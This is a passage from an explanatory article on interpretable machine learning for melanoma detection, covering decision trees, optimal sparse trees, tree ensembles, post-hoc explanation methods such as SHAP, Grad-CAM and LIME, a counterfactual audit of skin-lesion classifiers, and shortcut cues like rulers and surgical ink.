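| Total with the two questions | | 3.3 |
| All 20 lesions in one end node, called benign | 12.5% | 2.5 |

The single node has fewer expected errors, so the program removes both questions. Pruning like this usually makes the tree more accurate on new patients. But the tree now misses the one melanoma in the group, which is a reason to set the penalties for each type of error before pruning.

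### The C5.0 tree of Gareau and colleagues

Gareau and colleagues published a melanoma tree grown with C5.0 from the biomarkers they had computed for their earlier New York images. The data covered 112 lesions and 33 candidate biomarkers. The tree has 10 questions and 11 end nodes, and each question uses a different biomarker.

A dermatologist would immediately understand some of the questions, such as those about the number of colours, the size of the lesion and the asymmetry of its outline. Others, such as the two about how badly the edge curve fits, can't be answered without the software. Gareau and colleagues suggest that dermatologists could learn from such a tree and perhaps use it without a computer, but this would work only for the questions they can answer by eye.

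The tree is short enough to follow. If its nodes are numbered branch by branch from the top, as is usual in tree-drawing software, the longest path has six questions, and lesions reach node 4 after three questions and node 20 after four. These two end nodes hold 67 of the 112 lesions (59.8%). According to the drawing's legend, node 4 contains only naevi and node 20 only melanomas. However, the legend's list of seven pure end nodes omits node 20, so either the list or the description of node 20 must be wrong.

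The researchers report 98% sensitivity and 44% specificity for the C5.0 method. Surgeons had removed all the lesions because they looked abnormal, so the method would have spared 44% of the patients with benign lesions an operation. Rockefeller University's *Researchers develop automated melanoma detector for skin cancer screening* (2016) reports that the image set contained 60 melanomas and 60 benign lesions, which is a small sample for estimating either figure. C5.0 also performed best of about a dozen methods that the researchers tried on these images, so part of its lead is probably due to luck.

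The two accuracy figures were not measured on the tree in the drawing. To measure accuracy, the researchers repeatedly trained each method on a random 75% of the lesions and tested it on the other 25%, which produced a new tree each time. They then grew the published tree from all 112 lesions, which left none to test it on. Its pure end nodes show only that C5.0 could separate lesions when it was given their diagnoses. The low specificity on held-out lesions suggests that the tree would separate new cases much less cleanly.

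The formula for pruning also gives a rough idea of how reliable a pure node is. If the true share of exceptions in a node is r, the chance that n lesions include none is (1 − r)^n. This chance falls to 5% when r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is small. So if a node has 30 naevi and no melanomas, up to about 10% of the future lesions that reach it could still be melanomas. If the 67 lesions in the two large nodes divide about evenly, the limit is 9% for each. The other nine nodes share 45 lesions, an average of five each. For a pure node with five lesions, the exact formula gives a limit of 45%, so the node's purity is almost no evidence that future lesions there will be of the same class.

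Even these limits are too optimistic, because they assume that the node was defined before the lesions were collected, whereas C5.0 chose the cut-offs to make the nodes pure.

### Checking a tree

An auditor can check a single tree in ways that do not work for a neural network. First, the auditor can rewrite each path as a rule, as the lecture notes *Decision Tree Rules & Pruning* explain. The last end node in the four-node example above becomes "If the lesion has no blue-grey and is 6 mm wide or less, call it benign." A dermatologist who knows nothing about machine learning can object to this rule, because some melanomas are smaller than 6 mm. The training lesions happened to include no melanomas of that size without blue-grey.

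C5.0 can also produce a shorter set of rules that drops unnecessary conditions. In the thyroid example, 14 end nodes became seven rules. These are easier to read one at a time, but several can apply to the same patient and give different diagnoses. C5.0 then adds up the rules' votes, weighting each by the rule's estimated reliability, so an auditor has to check the votes as well as the rules.

The auditor can also check how many cases support each rule, because C5.0 prints the number of training cases that reached each end node and the number it misclassified. In the example, the rule that calls small lesions without blue-grey benign rests on 45 lesions with no errors, so the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of missed melanomas is 6.4%. If a missed melanoma is as bad as 10 false alarms, flagging is better only when the risk of melanoma is above 9%, so the benign verdict holds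 up. If a missed melanoma is as bad as 20 false alarms, that threshold falls to 4.8%, and 45 lesions are too few to justify the verdict.

An auditor can also challenge each threshold. Lesions of 5.9 mm and 6.1 mm look the same to a doctor, but the tree treats them differently. The auditor can move the threshold to 5 mm and count how many verdicts change. C5.0 has an option that softens thresholds by setting a lower and an upper limit around each one. For a lesion between the limits, it follows both branches and combines the results. A lesion with no blue-grey, halfway between the limits, would get a risk of 8%, the average of the risks for small lesions (0%) and large ones (16%).

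The program treats missing measurements in a similar way. If a photograph has no scale, so the diameter is unknown, C5.0 sends a fraction of the lesion down each branch, in proportion to the training cases there. With 25 of the 70 training lesions on the wide side, the risk is 25/70 × 16% = 5.7%, the same as it would be without the diameter split.

People can check a disputed case by hand. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees*, point out that people can work out a tree's predictions without a calculator. If the tree called a melanoma benign, the doctor can compare each step of the path with the photograph and see whether the program measured something wrongly or the rule was bad. A wrong measurement calls for a better measuring program, and a bad rule calls for more or better training cases.

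None of these checks can replace a test on new patients. A tree can have sensible rules and still miss many melanomas.

### Instability, correlated features and depth

Small changes in the training data can produce a very different tree. In the example with 100 lesions, suppose that another question, "does the lesion have three or more colours?", picks out 35 lesions with 17 melanomas. Its information gain is 0.197, slightly lower than the 0.202 for blue-grey, so the tree starts with blue-grey. Suppose a second pathologist then reclassifies one melanoma as a naevus, and this lesion has blue-grey but only two colours. The gain for blue-grey falls to 0.180 and the gain for the colour count rises to 0.223. The tree now starts with the colour count, and every question below it may change.

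Revising one diagnosis in 100 is a realistic change, since pathologists disagree about half of the borderline cases. Adding new patients has the same effect. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) describes a hospital that retrains its tree as records accumulate. Each time, the doctors get a noticeably different tree with hardly any change in accuracy, so they have little reason to trust the explanation in any one version.

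To measure how much two trees differ, Bertsimas and Digalakis match their paths and add up the differences. If one path requires a diameter above 6 mm and the other a diameter above 7 mm, on a scale from 0 to 20 mm, the difference is 1/(2 × 20) = 0.025. Paths that end in opposite verdicts add a much larger penalty, with a suggested value of 4 for a tree with two levels of questions. They then favour trees that change little. In six medical datasets, none of them about melanoma, this made the trees 38% more stable on average and reduced their predictive power by 4.6%. That loss might be too large for a melanoma classifier.

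Correlated features can make a tree unstable, and they also make it easy to misread. The two questions in the example overlap because blue-grey counts as a colour. Once the program has divided the lesions by one of them, the other adds little and may never appear in the tree, so a doctor could wrongly conclude that it does not matter. The tree of Gareau and colleagues leaves out 23 of the 33 biomarkers, but several biomarkers in their collection measure nearly the same thing, the misfit of the border curve.

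Depth is a problem because each level can double the number of end nodes. A tree ten yes-or-no questions deep can have 1,024 end nodes, more than 112 lesions could fill. Trees also need many questions to imitate a weighted sum such as the ABCD rule, in which more colours or structures can offset a low score for asymmetry. A tree has to represent each of these combinations separately. Van der Linden and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which a weighted sum determined the right answer. Greedy trees without a size limit were more accurate than small trees but needed many more nodes, and extra data made them much larger but only slightly more accurate.

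### Optimal sparse trees

Some of these extra questions are the fault of the greedy method. If the first question is a poor choice, the program may need many later ones to make up for it, as Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, explain. Their algorithm instead searches for the best tree as a whole. It scores each tree with

R = (share of training cases that the tree gets wrong) + λ × (number of end nodes)

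and finds the tree with the lowest R. The number λ is the price of an end node. If λ = 0.01, another end node is worthwhile only if it corrects more than one error per 100 lesions.

| Tree for the 100 lesions | Errors | End nodes | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions, all benign | 20 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Blue-grey only | 18 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Blue-grey, then asymmetry | 10 | 3 | 0.13 |
| Blue-grey, then asymmetry or diameter | 10 | 4 | 0.14 |

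If missed melanomas and false alarms have equal costs, both end nodes below the diameter question predict "benign", so the question corrects no errors and the third tree has a better score. The diameter question is useful only if missed melanomas have a higher cost, so R has to include the costs.

With ten yes-or-no features and at most four levels of questions, there are about 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees, far too many to score one by one. The algorithm can discard most of them in large batches. Suppose the best tree so far has R = 0.13, and the algorithm is working on a partial tree with three finished end nodes that already make 12 errors. Adding questions elsewhere cannot bring its R below 0.15, so the algorithm can drop this partial tree and every tree that contains those finished nodes. The data also limit how low R can be, because if a melanoma and a naevus have identical features, every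 tree gets at least one of them wrong.

Later algorithms also store the solutions to parts of the problem and reuse them. The algorithm that van der Linden and colleagues used took minutes for 1,000 cases with 300 yes-or-no features and four levels of questions. Most melanoma datasets with measured features are no larger than that.

In one comparison, optimal trees were more accurate than greedy trees of the same depth, by 1.3 percentage points with three levels, 1.6 with four and 1.7 with five. Greedy trees without a depth limit were very slightly more accurate than optimal trees with five levels, but they were five times as large. The main benefit of optimal trees is therefore that they are shorter for about the same accuracy, which makes them easier for a doctor to read.

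A tree is "optimal" only for the training cases and the chosen score. On small datasets, an optimal tree fitted too closely to the training cases unless the researchers tuned its size on held-out data. If melanoma is rare, the tree with the best score may be useless. Among 1,000 lesions with 10 melanomas, a tree that calls everything benign has R = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. A perfect tree with two end nodes also has R = 0 + 0.02 = 0.02, so no tree can score better than one that flags nothing.

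### Choosing among equally good trees

The fourth tree in the table above is nearly as good as the third, and there may be many more like it. Statisticians call all the models whose score is close to the best a Rashomon set, after the film in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a murder. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong et al., 2022) presents the first program that lists every sparse tree in such a set. If the best possible score is 0.13 and the user accepts scores up to 10% worse, the limit is 0.143 and the set includes the tree with the diameter question.

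These sets can be huge. For data on criminal reoffending, the researchers found about 10¹² trees within 15% of the best score. A doctor could not look through that many, but a program can search them for trees with particular properties, such as using only signs that dermatologists recognise. A natural next step would be to search for a tree as accurate as that of Gareau and colleagues but without the border-fit biomarkers, since one may exist.

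The sets also help with correlated features. Xin and colleagues calculated each feature's importance in every tree of a set. In the reoffending data, the number of earlier offences was very important in some good trees and less so in others. In a survey about coupons for bars, how often people went to bars was the most important feature in all the good trees. A doctor can rely much more on a finding that holds across all the good trees.

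Instability also seems less worrying when one can see the whole set of trees. When the researchers removed 1% of the cases from survey data, the best tree could change, but trees that had scored well mostly still did. They also proved how wide a set has to be to include the new best tree. In the example with 100 lesions and a best score of 0.13, the best tree after removing one lesion will be among those within 2/(100 × 0.13) = 15.4% of the old best score.

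For rare diseases, the user can replace the share of errors with balanced error, the average of the error rates for sick and healthy people. In one of the datasets, the best tree by ordinary accuracy had no questions and classified everyone the same way, while the best by balanced error had six end nodes. Xin and colleagues showed how to find the trees with low balanced error within a large enough set of trees with good ordinary accuracy. For larger datasets, *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) presents a faster way to approximate such sets.

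Two equally accurate trees can give different diagnoses for the same patient, in which case neither tree's path is a conclusive reason for a biopsy. A clinic would have to choose one tree in advance or treat disagreement among the accurate trees as a sign of uncertainty.

### Random forests and gradient boosting

Tree ensembles offer another way to deal with instability. A random forest grows each tree from a different random sample of the training cases, drawn with replacement, and considers only a random selection of features for each question. This makes the trees different from one another, so their individual errors partly cancel out. With B trees, the verdict for a lesion x is

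ŷ(x) = majority vote of T₁(x), T₂(x), …, T_B(x)

where T₁(x) is the verdict of the first tree.

In gradient boosting, where each tree corrects the earlier ones, the end nodes hold numbers instead of verdicts, and the prediction is their sum:

F(x) = F₀ + f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, F is usually the logarithm of the odds, and the probability of melanoma is 1/(1 + e^(−F)). If 20% of the training lesions are melanomas, F₀ = ln(20/80) = −1.386. If four trees then add 0.40, 0.25, −0.10 and 0.30 for a particular lesion, F = −0.536 and the probability is 37%. XGBoost, a widely used version, chooses each tree to minimise the prediction errors plus a penalty for complicated trees.

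In the C5.0 tutorial's thyroid example, the program grew ten trees in sequence, giving more weight to cases that earlier trees had misclassified. The first tree made 4 errors on 1,000 new cases, and the other nine made between 7 and 54 each. When the ten trees voted, they made 2 errors. The tutorial reports that using ten trees reduces errors by about 25% on average across many datasets.

Combining trees improves accuracy, but the doctor no longer has a single path to read. In a forest of 500 trees with six questions each, a verdict depends on 500 paths and up to 3,000 answers. If the vote is 270 to 230 for melanoma, no single path explains the verdict, because removing any one of them would not change it. Showing the doctor one typical tree is not enough either. In the thyroid example, one of the ten trees made 54 errors on its own and made sense only as a correction to the others.

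In principle, one large tree could reproduce any ensemble exactly, but it would be far too big to read. Two trees with four end nodes each can divide the lesions into as many as 16 groups, and ten such trees into as many as 4¹⁰, or about a million. The checks that work for a single tree fail for an ensemble because there are too many rules to read, most of the groups contain no training cases, and changing one disputed threshold usually doesn't change the diagnosis.

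Using only a few features does not solve this. In *Comparative Performance of Classical Statistical and Machine Learning Models for Melanoma Classification* (2026), researchers gave XGBoost four features: the patient's age and sex, the lesion's site on the body, and whether the lesion was melanocytic. They still describe the model as a black box and used SHAP values, a post-hoc method, to estimate how much each feature contributed.

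Some ensembles remain readable. If every tree in a boosted model has only one question, the program can add up the trees that use the same feature. The result is a table of points for each feature, much like the ABCD score, and a doctor can check it in the same way. Trees with two questions are harder to check because the points for one feature then depend on another feature.

Gareau and colleagues' main classifier is only partly interpretable, although they call it interpretable. It takes the median of the risk scores from about a dozen methods, including a C5.0 tree, a random forest and a neural network. A doctor can look at some of the biomarkers on the photograph, but nobody can follow how the methods turn them into a score. The C5.0 tree alone, whose decision path can be read, also did better on the small set of New York images, with 44% specificity against 36% for the whole collection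 at the same sensitivity of 98%.

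## Explanations added after training

Researchers produce post-hoc explanations of a random forest's or CNN's predictions by running a second program on the trained model. Some programs assign each feature a share of the prediction, and others mark the parts of the photograph that affected it most. Others fit a simpler model to the network's outputs or alter the photograph until the prediction changes. Any of these explanations can be wrong about the model, so they need testing too.

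### Dividing a verdict among features

SHAP, a common method for explaining tree ensembles, uses Shapley values. In cooperative game theory, these values divide a joint gain fairly among the players. In SHAP, the players are features, and the gain is the difference between the model's output for one lesion and a baseline output.

Suppose a random forest gives a melanoma risk of 0.10 to a lesion with neither blue-grey colour nor asymmetry, 0.30 to one with blue-grey only, 0.20 to one with asymmetry only, and 0.60 to one with both. If the baseline is a lesion with neither sign, SHAP has to divide a rise of 0.50 between the two signs. The amount each sign adds depends on which comes first, so SHAP averages over both orders:

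| Order | Added by blue-grey | Added by asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-grey first | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Asymmetry first | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two values add up to the full 0.50. With d features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v is the model's output when it has only those features. There are 2^(d−1) such sets. For the 33 candidate biomarkers behind the C5.0 tree, that is about 4.3 billion sets per biomarker. Kernel SHAP, a version that works with any model, avoids this by estimating the values from a random sample of sets.

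SHAP values do not tell a doctor how the features work together. A second forest can give quite different risks and have the same SHAP values:

| Signs present | First forest | Second forest |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Blue-grey only | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Asymmetry only | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the first forest, the two signs together add more than the sum of their separate effects, while in the second, each sign always adds the same amount. For a lesion with both signs, the SHAP values are 0.30 and 0.20 in either forest. If the doctor then decides that the lesion is symmetrical, subtracting the 0.20 for asymmetry from the predicted risk of 0.60 gives 0.40. This is right for the second forest but too high for the first, where the risk falls to 0.30. With a single tree, the doctor would find the new risk by following the other branch.

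Programs usually represent a missing feature by filling in values from other lesions, so the contributions also depend on which lesions serve as this baseline. If the features overlap, filling in values can produce impossible lesions, such as one with all six colours but no blue-grey. The model was not trained on such lesions, so its output for them may be meaningless.

SHAP also does not show whether a feature's contribution makes medical sense. If a forest gives weight to a misleading feature, a correct SHAP value reflects that weight.

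### From pixels to a score

A CNN calculates its features with convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image. A filter is a grid of weights, often three by three. At each position, the program multiplies each pixel by the weight over it and adds up the products. For example, a filter might have −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. On evenly coloured skin the products add up to 0. Where the brightness rises from 60 on the left to 160 on the right, they add up to 3 × (160 − 60) = 300. The results form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values along vertical edges where dark areas meet brighter ones on their right.

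Training sets the weights in the filters. Each layer has many filters, and the next layer's filters combine the maps that these filters produce. The network usually replaces negative values with 0, and it usually shrinks the maps so that later filters cover more of the photograph. Many networks reduce an image 224 pixels wide to final maps seven cells wide.

In the last step, the network averages each final map, multiplies each average by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. The total is a weighted sum like the ABCD score, but with far more than four terms. The network trained on skin lesions in *MelanomaNet* (Ilyosbekov, 2025) has 1,280 averages, none with a name, and 54 million weights in total.

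### Heat maps

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) goes back from the score to the final feature maps:

1. The program runs the photograph through the network and stores the final maps A₁, A₂, and so on.
2. For each cell of each map, it calculates how much the melanoma score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. This is the gradient.
3. It averages the gradients over each map, which gives one weight αₖ per map.
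4. For each cell, it adds up the maps' values, multiplied by their weights, and replaces a negative total with 0.
5. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the photograph and displays it as colours.

The heat in a cell is therefore max(0, Σ αₖAₖ). For example, if two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where their values are 4 and 1 has a heat of 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. A cell where their values are 1 and 5 has a sum of 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so its heat is 0.

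A heat map shows where the network found evidence but not which feature it used. Heat over a lesion could come from its colour, its pigment network or just its darkness, and these signs often overlap. The maps are also coarse. If each cell is 32 pixels wide, the invented 144-pixel-long lesion from the measurement example spans only four or five cells, too few to show a notch in its border.

In an early test of these methods on skin lesions, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, trained 30 CNNs to separate melanomas from naevi in HAM10000 images. The networks shared one basic design but differed in their training images and settings. Their average AUC was 0.85, on a test set of 200 melanomas and 200 naevi. The researchers then checked Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP in three ways:

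- **Repeating the explanation.** Grad-CAM produced the same map both times. Kernel SHAP, which samples at random, scored 0.92 on an index of image similarity where 1 means identical.
- **Scrambling the network.** Some explanation methods produce similar maps even after researchers replace the learned weights with random numbers, because they mainly trace edges in the photograph. That is dangerous for melanoma, where a highlighted border looks like a medical reason. Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP passed this check, since their maps changed when the weights did.
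- **Comparing equally accurate networks.** The maps from three networks with the same AUC differed by about 20% on the similarity index. For Kernel SHAP, some of this is sampling noise, because two runs on the same network already differed by 8%.

In one example, a network correctly classified a lesion as a melanoma with a probability of 0.999. Another network with the same AUC classified it as a naevus with a probability of 0.996, and its heat map highlighted the dark corners of the image, which appear when the dermatoscope's round view does not fill a rectangular photograph. The AUC did not reflect this difference in how the networks worked.

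Young and colleagues also found a naevus that all 30 networks classified as melanoma. The lesion had more than one type of pigment network, which can be a sign of melanoma, but the Grad-CAM map covered almost the whole lesion, so it could not show whether that was the reason. The researchers suggested using heat maps only as a warning. If a map highlights a clinically irrelevant area, the doctor can ignore the classification, but a map that highlights the lesion does not show that the classification rests on good reasons.

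Heat outside the lesion on a Grad-CAM map may mean that the network used the background or that the map is inaccurate. *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026) reports such maps and takes them as evidence that the network used the background. *Med-CAM* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM maps on HAM10000 images often spread into background skin, hair and lighting artefacts, and treats this mainly as a weakness of Grad-CAM. The map alone cannot show which explanation is right, so researchers would have to change the background and check whether the network's score changes.

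Measures of how well the heat matches the lesion can mislead too. Ilyosbekov reports a mean "lesion attention" of 0.60 and concludes that the network focuses mostly on the lesion. The related border measure is defined as the average heat inside the marked area, on a scale from 0 to 1. If lesion attention is calculated the same way, it does not measure how hot the surrounding skin was, so the conclusion does not follow. Ilyosbekov acknowledges that the explanations cannot guarantee that the network uses clinical logic. In one example, the network classified a lesion as melanoma with 100% confidence, while a second explanation method counted its asymmetry, border and colours as evidence against melanoma.

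Some published heat maps come from a different model than the one that made the diagnosis. The system in *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection* passes CNN features and measured features to a random forest and two other classifiers. Grad-CAM needs a neural network that runs all the way from image to prediction, so the researchers gave the CNN a new final layer, trained it further and applied Grad-CAM to that version. *Interpretable multimodal fusion for skin lesion classification* also presents heat maps for the network that extracts the features, not for the classifiers that make the diagnosis. A doctor who sees such a map beside a diagnosis could easily assume that it explains the diagnosis.

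### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the network's weights. It changes the photograph and records what happens to the score. Santos, Rezende and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Diagnosis of Skin Cancer Using Deep Learning*, applied it to a ResNet50, a widely used CNN, which they had trained to separate benign from malignant lesions with 92% accuracy. Their procedure had these steps:

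1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make 200 variants of the photograph, hiding each patch with a probability of one half.
3. Run the network on every variant.
4. Give more weight to variants that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's score from which patches are visible, and highlight the patches with the largest coefficients.

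Suppose a photograph has two patches, a lesion and a ruler. The network's score is 0.9 when both are visible, 0.5 with the lesion alone, 0.6 with the ruler alone and 0.2 with neither. The linear model that fits these scores is 0.2 + 0.3 × lesion + 0.4 × ruler. LIME would highlight the ruler first because it has the larger weight, and a doctor would have good reason to distrust the network's score.

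With dozens of patches, 200 variants cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and a second run draws different variants. The variants are also unlike anything in the training data, because real lesions do not have blank patches, so LIME may partly measure the network's reaction to the blanks.

Santos and colleagues tested how much LIME's explanations vary. They ran LIME twice on each of 30 randomly chosen test images and compared the two lists of most important patches using the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either. If one run picks patches 1, 2 and 3 and the other picks 2, 3 and 4, the index is 2/4 = 0.5. The index averaged 0.497, with a standard deviation of 0.473.

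The index measures how far two LIME explanations of the same image share patches, on a scale from 0 to 1. With an average near 0.5, its standard deviation can hardly exceed 0.5, so a value of 0.473 means that nearly all the images scored close to 0 or close to 1. LIME gave the same explanation twice for roughly half the images and two almost unrelated explanations for the rest. A doctor who ran it once would not know whether a second run would give the same explanation.

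### Surrogate trees

Santos and colleagues also replaced LIME's linear model with a decision tree, which they trained on variants of the photograph and the network's scores for them. The tree is a surrogate, a readable model that imitates a black box. It scored 1.0 on the same test, with no variation.

A perfect stability score shows only that the surrogate gives the same explanation each time it is run. Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate matches the network. Santos and colleagues report no fidelity error for either method, but a linear model would normally fit 200 random variants with at least some error. The network's output may have hardly changed from one variant to the next, which would explain the lack of error. LIME would then have ranked patches largely at random, and a tree with nothing to predict could have returned the same default list every time. This would produce both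 stability scores even if neither method explained anything.

A surrogate tree can have high fidelity to a network and still give the wrong reason for its verdicts. Suppose a network has learned to flag every photograph that contains a ruler as melanoma. Of 1,000 photographs, 100 contain a ruler. Doctors tend to measure large lesions, so 90 of those 100 lesions are wider than 6 mm, compared with 60 of the other 900. The tree's inputs include the lesion's diameter but not the presence of a ruler, so it learns the rule "wider than 6 mm means melanoma". It agrees with the network on the 90 wide lesions with rulers and the 840 small lesions without them, or 93% of all photographs. The rule is medically plausible, and retraining the tree would probably produce it again. But removing the ruler from a photograph would change the network's verdict and leave the tree's unchanged.

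*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Paccotacya-Yanque, Bissoto and Avila, 2024) compared seven explanation methods on one CNN with an AUC of 0.90. One method, CME, first predicts 25 clinical findings from the network's internal values and then fits a decision tree to those findings. The tree was the easiest explanation to follow, and a specialist could correct a finding and see how the diagnosis changed. But the paper warns that the tree can only use the listed findings, so it cannot show a shortcut the network has learned and can make the network seem more sensible than it is.

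CME's tree reproduced the network's diagnoses with an AUC of 0.88. The AUC measures how well the tree ranks pairs of lesions, not how often the two models agree, so it does not justify Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues' conclusion that about 10% of the tree's explanations are wrong. Their concern is still fair, because for some patients the tree will explain a diagnosis that the network did not give.

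Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and a fourth pixel-based method often highlighted different areas of the same photograph, even when the network had classified it correctly and with high confidence. Accurate explanations of the same calculation should broadly agree, so at least some of these were misleading. Most of the methods did highlight patches, gel bubbles or ruler marks in some images, which is useful for finding faults in a network.

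Few researchers check their explanations closely. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues reviewed 42 studies from 2020 to 2023 in which researchers explained networks for dermoscopic images. Researchers used pixel-based methods in 32 of these studies and measured the quality of their explanations in only nine. In 23, they did no more than a basic check, such as showing that the heat map highlighted the lesion.

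### An audit with altered photographs

A counterfactual image answers a different question: what would have to change in this photograph for the classifier to change its verdict? In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used such images to audit five classifiers:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier that its developers had described as performing at dermatologist level
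- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier, a later version of which received approval for use in Europe
- Scanoma, a smartphone app
- Smart Skin Cancer Detection, another smartphone app
- a classifier that the auditors built to resemble the winner of the 2020 ISIC melanoma competition

They first tested how well the classifiers separated melanomas from benign lesions that look like them. None did well on photographs from Stanford's clinics, the only test set known not to overlap with any classifier's training data.

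To make the counterfactuals, the auditors trained a generative network alongside each classifier. The network altered an image to move the classifier's output in a chosen direction, while keeping the image realistic and close to the original. An earlier version of this technique could also change details that did not affect the classifier. The auditors modified it to penalise such changes, so that any visible difference would probably affect the classifier's output. They trained ten generative networks, two per classifier, with one on 20,260 dermoscopic images and the other on 889 ordinary photographs.

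For each original image, the generative network produced a "benign" and a "malignant" version, on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold. The auditors compared these two versions with each other rather than with the original, so any change the network made to every image, such as a slight blur, would appear in both versions and not look like a cue.

The auditors discarded pairs that did not produce the intended verdicts or that had visible flaws, such as marks like water droplets. Two dermatologists then examined the remaining pairs separately, in random order, without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they said which image looked more like a melanoma and described every difference they noticed in their own words, so they were not limited to signs that the auditors expected. The auditors combined these notes over thousands of images.

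| Cue | Effect on the classifiers | Use in dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | A recognised warning sign |
| Atypical pigment network | Towards melanoma in DeepDerm and both apps, on dermoscopic images | A recognised sign |
| More colours | Usually towards melanoma | A recognised sign |
| Blue-white veil | Towards melanoma, mainly in the competition-style classifier | A specific sign of melanoma |
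| Brown spots on nearby skin | Depends on the classifier | Not in guidelines, though they can indicate sun exposure |
| Hair on nearby skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma on ordinary photographs | Not an established sign |
| Grooves in nearby skin | Towards benign in Scanoma and ModelDerm | Not an established sign |
| Pinker image | Depends on the classifier | None, as it probably reflects lighting or the camera |
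| Darker nearby skin | Towards melanoma on ordinary photographs | None, as it reflects skin tone, shadow or lighting |

The classifiers had therefore learned much of what dermatologists look for. Darker pigment was the most common difference, noted in most pairs. Other cues in the table could cause harm. If darker skin around a lesion raises the melanoma score, people with dark skin may get more false alarms. The effect was strongest in the competition-style classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. The auditors could not separate skin tone from lighting, because the generative network may change both at once.

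The auditors checked one finding directly by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by fixed amounts and running the classifiers again. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's melanoma scores and raised Scanoma's, as expected from the counterfactuals. DeepDerm's output fell by up to 0.17, so a change of lamp or camera setting could push a borderline lesion across the threshold. The auditors could not test most of the other cues this way, because no reliable tool could, for example, add an atypical pigment network and leave everything else unchanged.

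The counterfactuals also helped explain individual mistakes. Scanoma flagged a benign lesion partly because of an atypical pigment network and dark pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it. ModelDerm missed a melanoma, and its counterfactuals showed that it treated darker pigment as a sign of a benign lesion. Scanoma raised another false alarm partly because of the lack of visible grooves in the skin around the lesion.

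Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate, so a classifier whose reasons resemble a doctor's is not necessarily the most accurate.

The audit ranks differences by how often the dermatologists noticed them, which depends partly on visibility, so a subtle change with a large effect on the score could rank low. The dermatologists could record only what they could see and describe, and cues that are rare in the images, such as coloured patches, may not have come up. Even so, the audit provides much more information than a heat map, which could not have shown that a network responds to the tint of the whole picture.

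### Rulers, plasters and ink

Skin photographs contain many potential shortcuts because doctors are more likely to measure suspicious lesions, draw around them or photograph them with special equipment. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on public dermoscopy collections use skin tone, dark corners and rulers as cues. It cites an experiment in which Bissoto and colleagues erased the lesions from the training images. The resulting classifier still beat a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance, using only what was left of the pictures. The experiment shows how much diagnostic information the background contains, but not that a network trained on whole images depends on it to the same extent.

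Surgical ink is the best-documented case. Surgeons often mark a lesion with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined how this ink affected a CNN already approved as a medical device in Europe. Julia Winkler of Heidelberg University and colleagues found that the markings raised the melanoma scores of naevi and significantly lowered the CNN's specificity, as Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports. Because doctors mark lesions that look worrying, the software's error could reinforce their suspicion.

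Newer models have the same problem. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a test of general-purpose models that process both images and text. The researchers looked for internal patterns that influenced the malignancy verdict and matched them to named concepts. Two of the matches were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin). The pictures that activated these patterns most strongly showed blue or purple ink. When the researchers drew ink marks on computer-generated pictures of plain skin, the predicted probability of malignancy rose. The concept names alone would have misled a doctor, because bleeding under the skin sounds like a medical reason for the verdict.

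Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, searched for shortcuts inside a CNN trained on the ISIC 2019 images. They collected the image patches that most activated each unit in one of the last layers. They then used a second network, trained to match skin images with descriptions, to compare those patches with phrases such as "ruler" or "blue-white veil". Some units matched real signs of melanoma, while others responded to scale bars, blue plasters or reddened skin. The CNN used plasters and red skin as strong evidence against melanoma, and scale bars slightly more as evidence for melanoma than against it.

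Finding these units did not make the network easy to repair. Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 of the 512 units in the layer, all linked to shortcuts. On images without artefacts, accuracy on melanomas rose slightly, from 71.4% to 72.8% with the better of their two repair methods. But a reddish tint added to test images still reduced the pruned network's accuracy on lesions that were not melanomas by more than 20 percentage points. This is surprising, because the network supposedly treated red skin as a sign of "not melanoma". The tint may have changed the colour of the lesions as well as the skin. Retraining worked much better. The researchers removed images with artefacts from the training data and added rulers, plasters and red tints to others at random, so that these no longer predicted the diagnosis.

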